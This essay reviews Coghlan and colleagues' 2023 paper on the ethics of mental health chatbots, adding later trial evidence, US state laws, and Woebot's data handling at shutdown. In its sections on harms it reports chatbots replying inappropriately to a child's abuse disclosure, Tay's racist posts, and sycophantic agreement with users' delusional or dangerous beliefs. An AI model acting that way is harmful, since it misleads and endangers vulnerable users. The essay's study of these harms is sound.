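# Simon Coghlan and colleagues on the ethics of mental health chatbots

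## The paper, the chatbots it had in view and its five principles

A mental health chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language and gives information, advice or therapeutic exercises about mental health. People usually reach one through a smartphone app or website, often with no clinician taking part. In *To chat or bot to chat*, published in the journal *Digital Health* on 22 June 2023, Coghlan, Leins and colleagues discuss the ethical questions of whether a company or health service should offer such a program to people in distress and what the provider owes to users who confide in it.

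### The authors and their aim

All six authors had posts or studied at the University of Melbourne, and three belonged to its Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE, *The Ethics of Interacting with Machines*). Simon Coghlan, the first author, is a moral philosopher and veterinarian who lectures in digital ethics (*Dr Simon Coghlan*, a profile at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making). Marc Cheong lectures in information systems and works on the intersection of technology and philosophy (CAIDE, *Marc Cheong*). Kobi Leins managed programmes in humanitarian law, human rights law and disarmament for the United Nations and the Red Cross, and now advises on AI standards (ANU, *Dr. Kobi Leins*). Piers Gooding, a scholar of disability and health law, left Melbourne Law School in 2023 and teaches at La Trobe University (eMHIC, *Piers Gooding*). Susie Sheldrick wrote a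 doctoral thesis on AI and small rural businesses and later moved to Swinburne University (ADM+S, *Susan Sheldrick*). Simon D'Alfonso works mainly on digital mental health and heads computing in the digital division of Orygen, a youth mental health centre (National Elf Service, *Simon D'Alfonso*).

Coghlan and colleagues call their paper a critical review. They apply a short list of ethical principles to four issues (human involvement, evidence, data, and users who disclose crimes) and draw four recommendations from this analysis. They ran no experiment, surveyed no users and tested no chatbots. The paper has no methods section and does not measure how often chatbots help or harm.

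Coghlan and colleagues write for chatbot designers, providers, researchers and mental health practitioners. They don't list users or legislators as intended readers, though they want users to take part in design and say clearer laws would help.

### From ELIZA to Woebot

Joseph Weizenbaum, a German-American computer scientist, wrote the first program of this type, ELIZA, which Hospital + Healthcare's *Should chatbot psychologists be part of the health system?* dates to 1966. It imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who let clients lead the conversation. It matched patterns in what the user typed and returned stock replies. Weizenbaum meant it to show how superficial communication between people and machines was, but his assistant, who knew the program's purpose and limits, began telling it personal things. The tendency to credit computers with human traits and intentions, even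 when we know they lack them, is called the "ELIZA effect". Coghlan and colleagues return to it later because it gives users a reason to tell a chatbot what they might not tell a person.

The chatbots of the early 2020s differed in technique and purpose. A rule-based chatbot follows decision trees or if-then rules that its designers wrote in advance. Other systems respond more flexibly because they use machine learning, which derives patterns from data, and some of them need to collect and store a great deal of user data. As for purpose, Woebot gives advice and exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that teaches people to identify and challenge distorted patterns of thought. Wysa and Tess also guide users through exercises. Replika emulates emotion and psychological connection. Some chatbots only greet clients who are waiting online for a human therapist, or ask them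 questions and summarise the answers for the therapist.

Chatbots appeal to providers because they run day and night and draw no salary, though people still have to monitor and update them. The COVID-19 pandemic had also widened the gap between the need for care and its supply. Some research cited in the paper found that people prefer a chatbot to a human for embarrassing or stigmatised subjects. Other studies found that some people were reluctant to use chatbots because they were sceptical or worried about privacy and cost, and that people from poorer backgrounds were less willing to use them.

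To show what can go wrong, the authors list four failures:

- Lawbot, which Cambridge University students made to help victims of sexual assault navigate the legal system, was emotionally insensitive and applied an overly strict checklist to decide what counts as a crime. It directed users to a police station but not to support services, and could discourage them from seeking help.
- Several news agencies built "newsbots" in 2016 to personalise their content. The bots cost a lot to maintain, did not fit existing formats and personalised poorly, and journalists had little say in their development.
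- Poncho, a weather chatbot with a sassy cartoon cat as its front, sent people unrelated information and did not understand words such as "weekend".
- Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from what the public sent it on Twitter, produced racist, sexist and anti-Semitic posts. Microsoft shut it down after 24 hours.

None of these was a mental health chatbot. Coghlan and colleagues argue by analogy that mental health chatbots can fail in similar ways, and add that their users are more vulnerable. The analogy is good for Lawbot, whose users had suffered sexual assault, but rather weak for a weather service. They could have used a closer case from their own reference list, a 2018 BBC News report on child advice chatbots that failed to spot sexual abuse.

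### What the paper missed by a few weeks

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, seven months before the paper appeared. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text that writes new replies instead of picking them from a script. The paper mentions neither ChatGPT nor large language models. Coghlan and colleagues consulted their dated web sources between 8 November and 16 December 2022, so they were probably finishing their research when ChatGPT came out. They describe products from just before its release, though they expected the ethical issues to grow as chatbots became more sophisticated.

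Researchers at Curtin University compared data from before and after ChatGPT's arrival and found a rapid, major shift in public preference towards generative chatbots, which people valued for their natural conversation and apparent understanding. Older rule-based chatbots may have come to seem repetitive by comparison, according to the university's *Curtin study reveals rapid shift in public trust towards AI chatbot therapists*.

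Many people, especially young people, now ask AI chatbots for mental health advice. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported doing so in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a short report published by the US Government Accountability Office in November 2026. That matches a national survey by McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), in which the figure was 19.2% of 1,009 respondents, according to Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI for mental health* (2026).

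That survey did not separate therapy chatbots from general ones. Wei (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that many people use general-purpose chatbots for personal advice and therapy, although these were not designed primarily for emotional support. The difference between the two kinds matters for the paper's argument because Coghlan and colleagues have in mind a provider who decides to offer a mental health chatbot and can weigh the risks beforehand. When a teenager types a worry into ChatGPT, a provider may never have made that decision.

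### The five principles

Coghlan and colleagues take their ethical framework from Floridi and Cowls (2019), *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. Four of its principles come from medical ethics, where the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress introduced them in the 1970s. The fifth, explicability, was added for AI.

Floridi and Cowls were concerned that so many organisations had issued principles for AI that a company could simply choose the ones it liked best. They therefore compared six prominent documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration and a report by a committee of the British House of Lords. The six documents contained 47 principles in total. Most fitted under the four medical headings. The rest, which explicability covers, were requirements, in varying terms, that people be able to understand AI systems and hold someone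 to account for them. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) had put forward the five principles a year earlier in *AI4People*.

The middle column below gives the requirements as Coghlan and colleagues define them for mental health chatbots, and the right-hand column gives the principles' wider content in the source.

| Principle | Requirement for mental health chatbots | Scope in Floridi and Cowls |
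|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | Avoid causing users physical, social or mental harm | Privacy, security, caution about AI's capabilities |
| Beneficence | Do good or provide real benefit to users | Well-being, human dignity, a sustainable planet |
| Respect for autonomy | Respect users' values and choices | People's power to decide what to delegate to AI, and to take it back |
| Justice | Treat users without unfair bias, discrimination or inequity | Shared prosperity, solidarity, fairness |
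| Explicability | Be transparent to users about the technology and its effects, and accountable for its design and deployment | Intelligibility and accountability |

The adaptation narrows the principles' focus from society to the user. That suits a clinical setting, where one person's welfare is at stake, but it leaves out others, such as a child whom a user has abused. Yet the paper's later discussion of disclosed crimes centres on such victims.

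Coghlan and colleagues make a smaller change to explicability, replacing its first half, intelligibility, with transparency. For Floridi and Cowls, intelligibility means that both experts and lay people can understand how a system works. Transparency is not quite the same, because a provider can disclose a great deal that nobody understands. Coghlan and colleagues mostly make up for this difference in their recommendations, where they ask for special care to ensure that users with mental health problems have understood what they are told.

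Coghlan and colleagues give three reasons for preferring these five principles to the many others in AI ethics. Some of the others already fall under the five, as safety does under non-maleficence and responsibility under accountability. A longer, overlapping list would be confusing and harder to remember. Finally, the four medical principles have long been used in healthcare, whereas others, such as solidarity and dignity, are less well known and sometimes more contentious.

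Coghlan and colleagues make a sound case for brevity, but it would support any short list. Their appeal to a track record doesn't support explicability, which had none, and they exempt it. Their examples of contentious principles outside the five, dignity and solidarity, are also awkward. Floridi and Cowls had placed dignity under beneficence and solidarity under justice, so anyone who adopts the original framework adopts both.

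All five are prima facie principles, meaning that each is binding unless a weightier one overrides it in a particular case. The framework does not rank them. How they apply also depends on who is acting. A researcher may balance possible harm to participants against benefits to future patients, while a doctor outside research should ordinarily put current patients first. Practitioners who give a chatbot to their patients have stricter duties than technologists do. Coghlan and colleagues acknowledge that applying any of the principles takes judgement, so two conscientious providers could apply the framework to the same chatbot and disagree.

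### An earlier paper with the same principles

Coghlan and colleagues contrast the five-principle framework with earlier work, particularly that of three groups. Wykes and colleagues had judged mental health technologies by privacy, good development practice, feasibility and health benefit. Luxton and colleagues had drawn on machine ethics and professional codes. Lederman and colleagues, including D'Alfonso, had applied the four medical principles to a single online platform that some of them were developing.

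The contrast leaves out a closer predecessor, Nunes Vilaza and McCashin's *Is the Automation of Digital Mental Health Ethical?* (2021), which had applied the same five principles to CBT chatbots 22 months earlier. The later paper's 73 references do not include it.

Giovanna Nunes Vilaza, of the Technical University of Denmark, and Darragh McCashin, of Dublin City University, dealt with commercial chatbots that anyone can use without a therapist. Their main warning example is the therapy chatbot Woebot, which the BBC showed in December 2018 could miss a child in danger. When a 12-year-old wrote about being forced to have sex, Woebot replied that it showed how much the writer cared about connection, which was "really kind of beautiful". This exchange is better evidence about therapy chatbots than anything in the later paper's list of failures, though it doesn't show how often Woebot failed.

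Nunes Vilaza and McCashin ask providers to test their chatbots, tell users how far that testing has gone, protect data and consult vulnerable people during design. They want chatbots to supplement human care, not replace it. Coghlan and colleagues make similar requests but pay more attention to how much evidence is needed at a given level of risk.

Nunes Vilaza and McCashin go further on autonomy in their earlier paper. They warn that trust in a chatbot can become a one-sided bond, which leaves users dependent and open to manipulation, for instance by a company that wants to sell them something. Coghlan and colleagues tie autonomy mostly to consent and control over personal data, and they treat emotional connection mainly as a possible benefit to isolated people. D'Alfonso has separately warned that growing too attached could harm users, as Hospital + Healthcare reported.

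The framework was therefore not new in 2023, nor was its use on therapy chatbots. Coghlan and colleagues also cover chatbots that practitioners use alongside treatment, and they organize the discussion differently. Nunes Vilaza and McCashin take the principles one at a time, while Coghlan and colleagues start from practical issues, so readers can see how two principles conflict within one decision. Their most distinctive contribution is to ask whether anyone must report a crime that a user discloses to a chatbot. Nunes Vilaza and McCashin treated the Woebot exchange as a failure of safety but did not ask whom the company should have told.

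## Deciding whether a chatbot should be used

Coghlan and colleagues discuss human involvement and evidence as separate issues. The recommendations they draw from them, to weigh risk against benefit and to seek and disclose evidence, fit together as one procedure for a provider that is considering a mental health chatbot:

1. Define the problem that the chatbot should solve and its purpose.
2. Compare the likely benefits with the risks, including the risk that users miss human care that would be better for them.
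3. Seek evidence in proportion to the stakes. Highly at-risk users may call for well-conducted clinical trials, while less may do for people who are mildly unwell.
4. Tell users how strong the evidence is, so that they can accept or decline the chatbot on that basis.
5. Repeat the assessment when the system gets a new purpose or goes out of service.

A provider that follows the procedure may decide not to build the chatbot. Reassessment matters because a chatbot that is good enough to greet waiting clients may not be fit to treat them, and because users who depend on it lose their support when it closes. Coghlan and colleagues say only that patient and public involvement "might" be worth considering at this stage, although they later call for careful consultation with target users.

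### The argument about human care

Coghlan and colleagues recognise that chatbots offer constant availability, wider access and easier disclosure, but hold that they cannot fully recreate the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship of trust and shared purpose between therapist and client. Chatbots have no genuine empathy, cannot grasp the social, psychological and biological factors behind a person's difficulties, and give fairly generic support that in some ways resembles a self-help book. Woebot warned users that it was "not capable of really understanding what you need". Automation works by dividing a job into repeatable tasks, and Coghlan and colleagues argue that care cannot be fully reduced to tasks because it has an emotional and social side.

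Coghlan and colleagues conclude that chatbots may fail to help and may harm some people. Chatbots' lack of empathy supports the first claim better than the second. A self-help book has no empathy either, and few people would call it harmful for that reason. To cause harm, a chatbot must also give bad advice or keep someone from better care. Coghlan and colleagues are most persuasive about the risk to better care. They warn that chatbots may deflect people from essential services, encourage governments to replace human care with automated care, and, if hyped, shift research funding, though they don't estimate how often any of this happens. They also allow that a chatbot could satisfy both beneficence and non-maleficence if it offered some semblance of an alliance, or supported a human therapist, without doing harm.

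Coghlan and colleagues also treat weak evidence as a matter of justice. People with mental illness are often already worse off through lost work, stigma and isolation, and a poorly tested product exposes them to another risk. The injustice grows if a government uses the product as a reason to spend less on human care. This is a good argument, but they don't develop its counterpart, which is that people who cannot pay for therapy also lose the most when a useful chatbot is withheld.

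The standard of proportionate evidence is hard to apply to public apps. A clinic can assess its patients and offer a lightly tested chatbot only to those with mild symptoms. A company with a public app cannot reliably screen its users this way, and someone who is mildly unwell may be suicidal a few months later. The company would therefore need evidence on how the chatbot affects the most vulnerable people likely to use it, rather than the average user.

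### How much chatbots help

Coghlan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the evidence base was "just getting established". It is now much larger, though still not very good. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, pooled 29 randomised trials of 5,686 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. They reported results as Hedges' *g*, the difference in average change between the chatbot and control groups, divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples. A value of 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and a minus sign means that symptoms fell further with the chatbot.

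Three other syntheses give smaller or less certain effects. The first is a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* meta-analysis of 20 trials of generative chatbots, which Yesil (2026) summarises in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*. The second is *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*. The third, *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, pooled 11 trials with 2,220 people. The table gives effects at the end of treatment, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last two rows use closely related measures of standardised difference.

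| Synthesis | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | −0.55 (−0.70 to −0.40) | −0.26 (−0.37 to −0.14) |
| Generative chatbots, summarised by Yesil | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02) |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |
| *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* | −0.46 (−1.02 to 0.10) | Not pooled here |

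Some short-term relief from depression is therefore likely, while relief from anxiety is doubtful. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of their evidence as low to very low. Their prediction interval for depression, the range where the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from −1.23 to 0.13, so a provider could adopt a chatbot and see no benefit. By follow-up, the effect on depression had shrunk to −0.32 and the effect on anxiety was no longer significant. Longer-term evidence is scarce. In *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, Yesil (2026) reports that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year.

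Newer technology has not clearly produced better results. Sixteen of the 29 trials in Gong and colleagues' review tested rule-based chatbots, which reduced depression about as much (−0.59) as chatbots that used AI (−0.52).

The best-known trial of a generative chatbot is more encouraging. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 Therabot, which Dartmouth researchers had built on expert-written therapy dialogues, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. After four weeks, scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat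 clinical level mental health symptoms*. The effects on anxiety and weight concerns were large by the usual convention.

The difference of 3.5 points is a better guide to Therabot's contribution than the full drop of 6.13, because people on the waiting list improved too. Participants knew which group they were in, so their expectations may explain part of that difference. The National Elf Service also notes that about 27% of participants were receiving other treatment and that the sample was well educated. Heinz and colleagues want future trials to compare Therabot with an active alternative and with in-person therapy.

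Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, made one such comparison. For three weeks, 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment used a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, talked to ordinary ChatGPT, or did neither. Both chatbots lowered PHQ-9 scores more than no treatment did, by 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations, and the difference between them was not significant. Neither did better than no treatment on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale. The trial was too small to show that the two chatbots are equally effective. Still, a provider following the procedure may have chosen the wrong alternative if it tests its product only against no treatment, because many of its users already have ChatGPT.

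How chatbots compare with therapists is still largely unsettled. Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong (2026) examined 14 earlier reviews in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* and listed the lack of comparison with traditional therapy among the reasons the evidence remains inconclusive. The trials therefore provide more evidence on whether a chatbot is better than waiting than on whether it can replace a therapist.

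### Empathy, alliance and skill

Therabot's users did report an alliance, rating it 3.59 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, which Heinz and colleagues consider similar to ratings in outpatient psychotherapy. For a rough comparison, patients in a European trial, *Clinical Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Blended Treatment for Major Depression*, gave 3.97 to CBT that combined a therapist with online modules and 3.41 to usual care. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) accordingly described users' trust in Therabot as comparable to trust in a mental health professional. However, no group in the Therabot trial saw a therapist for comparison, and the questionnaire measures how users feel about the relationship, not whether the chatbot understands them.

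Coghlan and colleagues may be right that a chatbot feels nothing for its user, but the evidence is against their suggestion that this lack of empathy might compromise engagement. Participants used Therabot on 24 days on average and sent it 260 messages.

Studies of chatbots' replies have found a different weakness. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) wrote two fictional cases, one about a relationship and one about depression that led to suicidal thoughts. They gave the same messages to 17 licensed therapists and to several general and companion chatbots, then counted the techniques in the replies. On average, therapists asked the client to say more 6.6 times, compared with 3.4 times for chatbots. Chatbots made 7.4 suggestions to the therapists' 3.0, and gave reassurance 1.6 times to the therapists'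 0.2. The groups did not differ significantly in expressing sympathy, and they named the client's emotions equally often.

The chatbots sounded kind but gave advice before gathering enough information. Scholich and colleagues concluded that general-purpose chatbots were unsuitable for these conversations, particularly in a crisis. Their study used a fixed script, so nobody's questions were answered, and the chatbots dated from May 2024, several generations ago. But a later study had similar results. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that researchers who scored live sessions found remarkable empathy but inconsistent adaptation of CBT techniques to the individual. So far, the evidence supports Coghlan and colleagues' complaint about generic support more than their complaint about warmth.

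There is also evidence against the claim that chatbots cannot match therapists' skills. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that an AI system scored higher than human therapists on CBT in a trial by Limbic, a company that sells therapy software. All the trial's sessions were by text, and Limbic's interest in the result is a reason to repeat the trial independently. If the finding holds, the claim is wrong for at least some systems and some tasks.

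### How much chatbots harm

There is plenty of evidence that chatbots can cause harm, but it is hard to estimate how often they do. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) covers 119 articles. Across the 32 conceptual articles, Diel and colleagues counted 22 kinds of harm, including false information, dependence, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when their beliefs are delusional or dangerous. They call this conceptual work speculative because it does not establish how often the harms occur.

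Diel and colleagues found 29 studies of chatbots as mental health support. In 18 of these, researchers gave chatbots invented cases or test questions, which can show that a dangerous reply is possible but not how it affects a reader. Only two studies examined conversations between patients and chatbots. Diel and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet researched whether inappropriate replies worsen users' mental health.

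It is also unclear whether dependence on chatbots causes distress or results from it. Many studies link heavy emotional reliance on chatbots with depression and loneliness, but one that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, while dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Distress may lead people to turn to chatbots. If so, the people most attracted to the product are also those for whom the provider needs the best evidence, because chatbots could still be unsafe for them.

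Therapy trials do little to fill the gap. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a narrative review, found no report of a serious adverse event directly attributable to a chatbot, but also found that researchers recorded such events inconsistently. A deeper problem, according to Diel and colleagues, is that trials mostly test purpose-built or supervised chatbots, whereas many of the most serious reports, including suicides and delusions, concern people who used general-purpose chatbots on their own. A provider therefore cannot simply weigh the benefits found in trials against the harms reported from unsupervised use.

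Staff supervising Therabot checked its replies after it had sent them, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses. At the same rate, staff at a service with 1,000 users would have to intervene about 260 times in a comparable period. To find those cases, they would have to check roughly a quarter of a million user messages, as well as the chatbot's replies. This supports Coghlan and colleagues' warning that moderating a chatbot can take staff away from patients.

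### Weighing a waiting list

Coghlan and colleagues give an example of the principles in conflict. A client faces a long wait for a practitioner, and the only available option is a chatbot that could help temporarily but carries some risk of harm. They judge that beneficence may override non-maleficence in that situation, but that the answer may differ in other circumstances.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people are waiting, and that the chatbot would moderately help 100 who would not have improved without it and seriously harm 10. If one serious harm counts as much as *w* moderate benefits, the net benefit is 100 − 10*w*, so the chatbot does more good than harm only if *w* is below 10. Someone might accept a value that low if they think of serious harm as a bad month, but not if they think of it as a suicide attempt.

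The example's assumption that the clinic has only one option also needs checking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the clinic could instead offer a supervised chatbot to half as many people, helping 50 and seriously harming 2.

| Weight of one serious harm (*w*) | Unsupervised, 1,000 people | Supervised, 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +50 | +40 |
| 8 | +20 | +34 |
| 20 | −100 | +10 |
| 30 | −200 | −10 |

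If the weight *w* is below 6.25, the unsupervised chatbot is better because it reaches more people. Between 6.25 and 25 the supervised one is better, and above 25 the clinic should offer neither. Deflection, where people give up their place in the queue because the chatbot seems sufficient, can also change the result. If 20 people did this and each lost therapy worth three moderate benefits, the unsupervised total at *w* = 5 would fall from +50 to −10.

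A sum like this also doesn't show who is harmed. If all 10 people harmed were among the 100 most severely ill on the list, justice would be a reason to keep the chatbot from that group and give them the next appointments, even if the total for everyone was positive.

The principles do not supply *w*. This is a familiar objection to principle-based ethics, and the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt raised a related one against AI ethics in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). He argued that doctors can work with broad principles because they share the aim of serving patients and have long-established norms, tested methods for putting principles into practice, and legal accountability, while AI developers have much less of this.

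Coghlan and colleagues anticipate this point and reply that the principles guide judgement without replacing it, and that uncertainty is common in healthcare. In their view, people should estimate how large and how likely the harms and benefits are, as well as they can, before weighing them. The principles also give some direction, since a chatbot that risks considerable harm needs firmer evidence before launch.

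The reply works well for a clinician who knows the patient and answers to a licensing board. It is less reassuring for a company that profits from launching the chatbot, estimates the harms itself and never has to state how much weight it gave them. The procedure would be stronger if providers had to publish their estimates and weights along with the evidence. Others could then challenge a specific estimate or weight, which is easier than challenging a general assurance that the benefits outweigh the risks.

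Looking for arrangements that avoid the conflict would also help. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026) gave students with mild to moderate symptoms four weekly group sessions led by people, and a chatbot for support between sessions. Of the 19 students who started, 17 finished. Their anxiety scores fell by 3 points on a 21-point scale, and the researchers recorded no adverse events. The study had no control group and excluded suicidal students, so it shows only that the combination is workable. But the combination is close to the use that Coghlan and colleagues regard most favourably, in which a chatbot adds to human care.

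### Fixed rules in US states

Some US states have taken part of the decision away from providers. Under Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025, a licensed professional must conduct any therapy offered to the public, including through AI. These professionals may use AI for administrative and supplementary work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate therapeutically with clients. Violations can cost up to $10,000 each. Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, also from 2025, bars companies from offering AI systems programmed to do what would count as professional mental healthcare if a person did it, and from claiming that their systems can provide such care.

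In Illinois, a clinic may not give clients on its waiting list a therapy chatbot, whatever the value of *w* and even if the expected benefits far exceed the harms. The rule would probably also forbid the arrangement that Tulbure and colleagues tested, since their chatbot talked to participants about therapeutic exercises between sessions. This is a real drawback, but the state does not have to trust a company's estimate of its own product's risks. An inspector can also check whether a licensed professional conducted the therapy far more easily than whether someone weighed five principles conscientiously.

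The Illinois act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and Nevada's ban on products covers systems specifically programmed for such care. Both laws may therefore not apply to a general-purpose chatbot that a distressed person confides in, even though they cover a cautious company's tested therapy product. Diel and colleagues found that many of the most serious reports involved general-purpose chatbots.

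Utah's House Bill 452 of 2025 is closer to Coghlan and colleagues' approach. It permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human. It also gives suppliers a legal defence if they adopt and follow a written policy covering the chatbot's purpose and limits, the involvement of licensed therapists, and safety testing before and after release. This gives suppliers a legal incentive to follow much of the five-step procedure. More legislation may come. By March 2026, lawmakers in 27 states had introduced 78 bills on mental health chatbots that year, according to Intelligibberish.

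## Handling personal data, disclosed crimes and accountability

Coghlan and colleagues give two recommendations for the period after a mental health chatbot launches, when its provider begins to collect what users type when they are distressed. Recommendation 3 covers personal data in general, and Recommendation 4 covers users who disclose a crime such as child abuse or domestic violence.

### Risks to users' data

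Designers often train chatbots on existing records, such as past conversations between a service and its clients. If those records include few members of some group, the chatbot may serve that group badly and still look reliable overall. For example, if a chatbot gave correct information to 95% of a majority that made up 90% of its users, but to only 65% of everyone else, its overall score would be 92%, which could easily satisfy a provider.

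Coghlan and colleagues consider such a gap a breach of justice. Their evidence comes from facial recognition and programs that predict reoffending, and they name no mental health chatbot with a measured bias. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a bias. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that reviews the privacy of consumer products, could not tell whether Woebot's algorithm was biased and noted that the same is generally true of proprietary systems.

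Users' privacy is also at risk. Even if a company strips names from its records, someone may still be able to identify a user by combining the remaining details, such as an age, a small town and an unusual job, with other sources. Hackers may also steal the records. Coghlan and colleagues point out that a loss of privacy can itself cause mental harm, which goes against non-maleficence, and that it reduces users' control over personal information, which goes against autonomy.

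Resale is also a transparency problem, because users cannot give informed consent to the sale of their data if they don't know that a company may sell it. The Mozilla Foundation warns that the strict US health privacy laws covering conversations with a human therapist don't always cover those with a chatbot, so Americans may assume they have protection that they lack.

Taken together, the paper's discussion of data and Recommendation 3 ask a provider to:

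- explain what the chatbot collects, how the provider uses it and who else may receive or buy it, with special care for users whose condition affects their understanding
- get informed consent before taking sensitive information
- keep the data secure, with advice from specialists in privacy, security and consumer protection
- train the chatbot on data that represents the people who will use it
- decide how to store or destroy the data safely after the chatbot's retirement, and notify users.

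It is hard to give users understandable notice of how their data will be used. Woebot Health's *Privacy Policy* (2022) opened with five short commitments in plain words, among them that "What you write to Woebot is private" and that the company never sold personal data to advertisers. Further down, the company reserved the right to share de-identified data, and to sell or transfer users' information in a merger or bankruptcy. In one passage it allowed itself to share transcripts to provide or improve the service or to protect people, but in another it said that it never shared them without consent.

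Under one clause, anyone who used the app acknowledged having read and understood all this. The company was more open than it would have been with a bare legal text, but the clause assumes that users understand, and Coghlan and colleagues want providers to make sure that they do.

### What happened to Woebot's data

Woebot Health told users by email that it would retire its app on 30 June 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Users could download their conversations until that day, and the company pledged to anonymise all account data after 31 July. Refractor's *Therapy shock* also reports the email, the offer of chat logs and the company's reassurances about privacy. HLTH published its report on 28 April, so users had about two months' notice. The company therefore met the paper's recommendation on notification.

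It is less clear what happened to the data. HLTH, relying on another outlet, Behavioral Health Business, described a pledge about "account data", which does not show that the company kept it. The company's 2022 privacy policy used that term for details such as a user's email address, birthdate and password, and listed conversations separately. If the company used the term in the same way in 2025, the pledge did not cover what people had told Woebot.

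Even a pledge that covered everything would not have guaranteed deletion, because the 2022 policy no longer treated data as personal once it was de-identified, so the company could keep using and sharing it. Coghlan and colleagues warn that such data can sometimes be traced back to a person.

The outcome was clearer for British users two years earlier, when the company withdrew the app from the UK. Racing Welfare (2023), a charity for people who work in horse racing, had offered Woebot since 2020. It told users that the company would email them twice, let them download their side of the conversations until 24 April and delete all user data on 1 May. In its *Woebot Update*, GroceryAid similarly told grocery workers that their data would be deleted.

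Coghlan and colleagues accept either safe storage or destruction of user data after a chatbot is retired. Deletion seems the better default, except for users who agree to let researchers keep their data. A company that has closed a product has less reason to spend money on protecting its old records, and may have few people to do it. STAT (2025) reported that Woebot Health, after closing its chatbot, carried on with a team of nine working on something new.

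### Why users disclose crimes, and who must report them

People may tell a chatbot about a crime for the same reasons they tell it other secrets. It seems anonymous, they don't expect it to be shocked, and the ELIZA effect may make them feel they have a relationship with it. In *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023) describe an invented patient, Jane, who discusses more intimate matters with a chatbot than she did with her therapist. She also overestimates how much it can help her, an error they call a therapeutic misconception.

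This error could be dangerous for a victim of abuse. A child may believe that someone will act on what they tell the chatbot, when no human ever reads the message. According to Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, the UK Children's Commissioner judged Woebot ill-equipped for use because it could not respond properly to child sexual abuse.

Some jurisdictions require mental health practitioners and certain other professionals to report suspected abuse. Coghlan and colleagues say it may be less clear whether this duty extends to a company that supplies a chatbot or merely stores its data. They call for legal research across jurisdictions but don't attempt any.

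Woebot Health's 2022 policy allowed the company to disclose personal data if it believed in good faith that this was appropriate to protect someone's safety or assist an investigation, but did not commit it to doing so. When the app detected concerning language, it suggested other resources. The company might also inform a care team, but only if the user was in a clinical partner's programme.

Where no law settles whether to report a disclosed crime, the provider must rely on the principles, which conflict. Beneficence and justice favour reporting a credible disclosure, because silence may leave a victim in danger. Non-maleficence is a reason for caution, because a report may make things worse for a user who is already unwell. So is justice, because a mistaken report wrongs an innocent person. If mistaken reports became common, people might stop trusting chatbots and lose whatever benefit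 they had from them.

Coghlan and colleagues leave autonomy out of their discussion of disclosed crimes, although it was central to their treatment of data. The omission matters most for adult victims. A woman who describes her partner's violence may not want the police involved, perhaps because she fears how her partner will react. Coghlan and colleagues also don't distinguish victims from perpetrators, or old crimes from continuing ones. A child who lives with an abuser needs immediate protection, whereas an adult who recalls childhood abuse by a relative now dead needs support.

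Under Recommendation 3, providers must be open about how they use data, so they must also warn users that they scan messages and may report them. The paper doesn't spell out this consequence. Some people will then keep quiet, including some who need help. That is a drawback, but a provider that invites users to confide in it and reports what they say without warning has misled them.

### Scanning for disclosures

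Coghlan and colleagues suggest a two-stage system. Software scans everything users type, using keywords or more advanced language analysis. If it finds signs of an emergency, or of something beyond the chatbot's remit, it passes that part of the conversation to an experienced human moderator, who decides whether to report it.

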